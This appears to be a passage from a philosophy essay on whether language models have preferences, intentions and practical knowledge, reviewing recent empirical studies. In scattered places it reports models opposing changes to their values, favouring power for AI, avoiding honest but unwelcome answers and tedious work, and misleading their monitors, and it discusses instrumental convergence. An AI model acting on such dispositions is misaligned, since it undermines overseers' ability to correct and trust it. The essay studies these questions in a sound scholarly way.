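They also say that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out the turns. But they don't think the idea of agency requires someone else to set an agent's goals, since people and animals revise their ends as well as their plans.

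### Whether language models have stable preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for a set of numbers that would predict each model's choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

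Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The further *x* is above *y* in average value, the closer this probability is to 1. If the numbers predict the choices well, the preferences are coherent.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, who prefers the first of three cities to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most over 60% of the time.

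All of this concerns what models say they prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items, such as sorting 10 words or 20. For tasks with the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, like sorting words, than for creative ones, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

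In another experiment, each model chose 900 times between two questions to answer. Nearly every model's favourite questions invited the abstract reflections that models tend to write when they can write anything. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Wang and colleagues doubt that training easily explains these preferences, since developers want models that do dull work and help people with practical problems. But the researchers had no access to the models before they were trained as assistants, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from.

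More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, but this trend depends partly on models that favour whichever option appears in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened for the questions, and for a set of occupational tasks they could no longer distinguish it from chance (r = −0.25, p = 0.42). They prefer to keep these models in, because preferences that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That seems right about coherence, but choosing an option because of its position isn't evidence that a model wants anything. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of 30 models, where several families often reversed their choice between a short-term and a long-term option when the two changed places.

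Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. Five models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Over more than 1.2 million choices, the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated such a rate for GPT-4o, which would apparently give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These rates may depend on the task as much as on the model.

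Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, ranked countries differently depending on the task in 33 of 60 comparisons, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. More capable models may be more coherent within a setting but less consistent across settings, though five models are too few to establish this.

A model could have desires even if its choices change with the setting. Mara might recommend one film to a colleague and another to her sister while still wanting to see the same film herself. Similarly, a model writing a school essay may choose what suits an essay. But it is hard to say which setting, if any, reveals what the model prefers. A question without any task is also a setting, and Trhlik and colleagues found that models' choices there were distinctive too, not an average of their choices in other settings.

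### Whether a preferred outcome motivates a model

If Mara badly wants to travel, she will probably work harder to get a ticket than to get something she doesn't care about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models behave like this. They first used each model's choices to infer how it ranked outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

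Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations as competition entries. According to the instructions, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

Leaving ties aside, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%). Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models hadn't already been doing their best, though, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to do well, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging.

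The models may not have believed the sponsor existed. Their work did get worse when the sponsor promised a harmful outcome, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done when the sponsor promised nothing. This shows that text about consequences can affect their work. But training to avoid harmful material might have this effect even if the models had no belief about whether anyone would pay, so the experiment doesn't rule out disbelief.

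If the models did believe the promise, and a desire is the disposition that the Humean derivation took it to be, then they desired the outcomes they ranked highly only very weakly or not at all. Zhou and Ackerman draw much the same conclusion. Someone who thinks that a final desire and a belief about means can fail to combine, as Smith's theory allows, could say instead that the models wanted the outcomes but neglected the means, and the essays would look the same in either case.

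This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models choose some tasks over others and then do them. In that experiment a model chose an activity, while Zhou and Ackerman offered a distant result that good work would bring about. Models could be drawn to certain activities without working harder for results they rank highly. The argument for instrumental convergence depends on systems working for results, because acquiring resources is seldom attractive as an activity.

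Zhou and Ackerman tested only four kinds of writing and left out the most advanced models because of the cost. They also report an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks.

### A causal definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that could apply to machines. They define only the intention *with which* someone acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future, citing an encyclopedia article by Setiya.

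Suppose an agent does *a* rather than *b*. On their definition, the agent intends to cause an outcome by doing *a* if *b* would have been at least as good for the agent had it also been certain to cause that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he could get the insurance money without a fire, he would no longer want to start one, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

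People can also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes, *Y*, that accounts for the choice. If π is the policy the agent follows and π′ is an alternative, they require that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes in *Y* fixed as π would have made them],

where E[U] is the agent's expected utility, and that no smaller set would do.

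A necessary step towards an end usually counts as intended too, since the agent would skip it if it were going to happen anyway. In this respect the definition resembles means-end coherence. But it applies to agents that choose whatever they expect to be best, so it can't explain Mara's mistake about the alarm. We also learn little from it about whether plans last. Ward and colleagues think it captures commitment because an agent chooses a whole policy, including its later decisions. But an agent can choose a policy and then abandon it when something more tempting comes along.

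To find out what a system intends without knowing its goals, they propose guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the system then behaves differently. They warn that this test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him, since it stopped helping once he already knew. But the added sentence, which named the explosive in English, may have changed how GPT-4 represented the request or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

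Trhlik and colleagues found that a change of task can alter a language model's choices even when no outcome has been secured. This is a serious problem for applying Ward and colleagues' definition to language models. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models meet the definition's main assumption, that the system makes the best use of a causal model of its surroundings.

### Plans that last

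Chai and Railton say that most modern AI agents already have components for planning and memory. Suppose a programming agent writes in its notes that it will repair a program's calculations before changing its layout, and the software shows it these notes at every step. The plan persists and keeps the agent from starting with the layout. By the functional test, this is some evidence of an intention, and it doesn't seem to matter that the plan is stored in a file, since Mara might keep her plans in a diary.

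But Bratman's planners also need a special reason to give up a plan. To test for this, we could offer the agent a slightly more attractive task halfway through, and make the same offer to a similar agent that hadn't made a plan. If both switched equally often, the first agent would be using its plan as little more than a reminder of what to do next.

Wang and colleagues gave each model up to ten turns of "free time" with internet access and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 often made mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, while weaker models tended to get confused by the tools and stop early. More capable models used more turns and more tools, but they also covered more topics in a session, so this is better evidence that they can stay active than that they follow a plan.

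### Whether models know what they are doing

Language models often describe their own values inaccurately. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country above people from another, although its choices imply that it does. Wang and colleagues cite work by Hua Shen and others that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. These findings are poor evidence about practical knowledge, which is knowledge of what one is doing, because a person can be wrong about how patient she is and still know, without looking, that she is typing.

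Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a test. Each model wrote down which task it would do and then started work. When a model did the task it had named, it had correctly said what it would do without first observing itself do it.

A simpler explanation is that a language model produces each piece of text in response to the text before it, including its own, so it might have continued with the named task even if somebody else had written that line. Researchers could check this by secretly replacing the line with one that named the other task. If the model then did that task, its behaviour would resemble that of Velleman's diner, who orders the salad because she expects to. But we would still have no evidence that the model wanted to know what it was doing.

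Even reliable self-prediction would not supply that evidence. A driverless car might have a screen that shows passengers its next turn. The screen is nearly always right, and it draws on the route plan, not on sensors that detect the turn. If a fault made the screen show a left turn when the plan was to turn right, the car would still turn right, because nothing in the car tends to make the prediction come true. By contrast, the expectations in Velleman's theory and the desire-like beliefs in Setiya's help to bring about what they represent.

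### Whether models act to fit a picture of themselves

Another of Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons looks more like Velleman's aim. They told a model that it was either a "world-class" or a "skilled" essayist, translator and so on. Work done under the "world-class" description won 61.2% of the time overall and 74.4% for essays.

However, Zhou and Ackerman supplied this description, and developers train models to follow instructions, so the model may simply have treated "world-class" as a request for better work. A more informative test would give a model a description it could live up to only by doing something its user didn't want, though even then the model might be treating the description as an instruction.

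Wang and colleagues' finding about tedious tasks counts a little against the idea that models act to fit a picture of themselves. They mention research suggesting that a language model's behaviour mostly follows a persona, and developers train models to be helpful assistants. Avoiding dull work doesn't fit that persona very well. But we don't know that a model pictures itself as a helpful assistant, and its picture of itself might include a dislike of boredom.

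Chai and Railton doubt that there is a unified self for such a picture to describe. They say chatbots only simulate traits like supportiveness in a shallow way. But they think neural networks could in principle acquire models of themselves and use them to assess which of their internal processes lead to harm. Such a model would be useful to an agent that aimed to understand itself, but having one wouldn't show that a system had this aim. A driver can use her knowledge of her car's width to avoid scraping it without having any interest in understanding the car.

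### What taking the means shows

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation could lead to either of two results. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the better result, and another only 20%. Larger models tended to value a starting situation more when it was more likely to lead to the better result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities in their analysis, which suggests that the models' rankings reflected how likely each situation really was to lead to each result.

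This is evidence that models can work out what a means is worth, but not that they will use it. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggests that they sometimes won't.

The same study gives mixed support to predictions about power. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but larger models didn't favour them more than smaller ones did. Larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, with some exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, which fits Bostrom's prediction about goal preservation. Mazeika and colleagues say, however, that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Models may have learned all these preferences from what people have written about AI rather than by working out what would serve their goals.

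Chai and Railton accept a version of instrumental convergence, since they expect AI agents in general to care about having the freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals. They note that some language models have already misled people trying to monitor them. But they also see grounds for hope in the same motives. An AI that dominated everyone would threaten other AI agents as well as people, so both would have reason to accept rules of mutual restraint. This argument works best when no agent expects to win, because an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, might do better by its own standards without the rules.

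None of this settles whether a norm binds these systems. If a programming agent fixes a bug that stops a program from running, it has taken the means to the end its user gave it. We can explain this by its training, without claiming that it ought to do anything.

An agent that wrote "I should have tested this first" and went back to do so would seem to be treating its omission as a mistake, though training can also produce such remarks because systems that check their work get better results. Smith would ask whether the agent believed that its omission left it open to criticism, and we couldn't tell from the remark alone. If it did, it would accept an instrumental norm. Setiya and Velleman could agree that it accepted the norm and still disagree about whether being an agent gave it any reason to comply.
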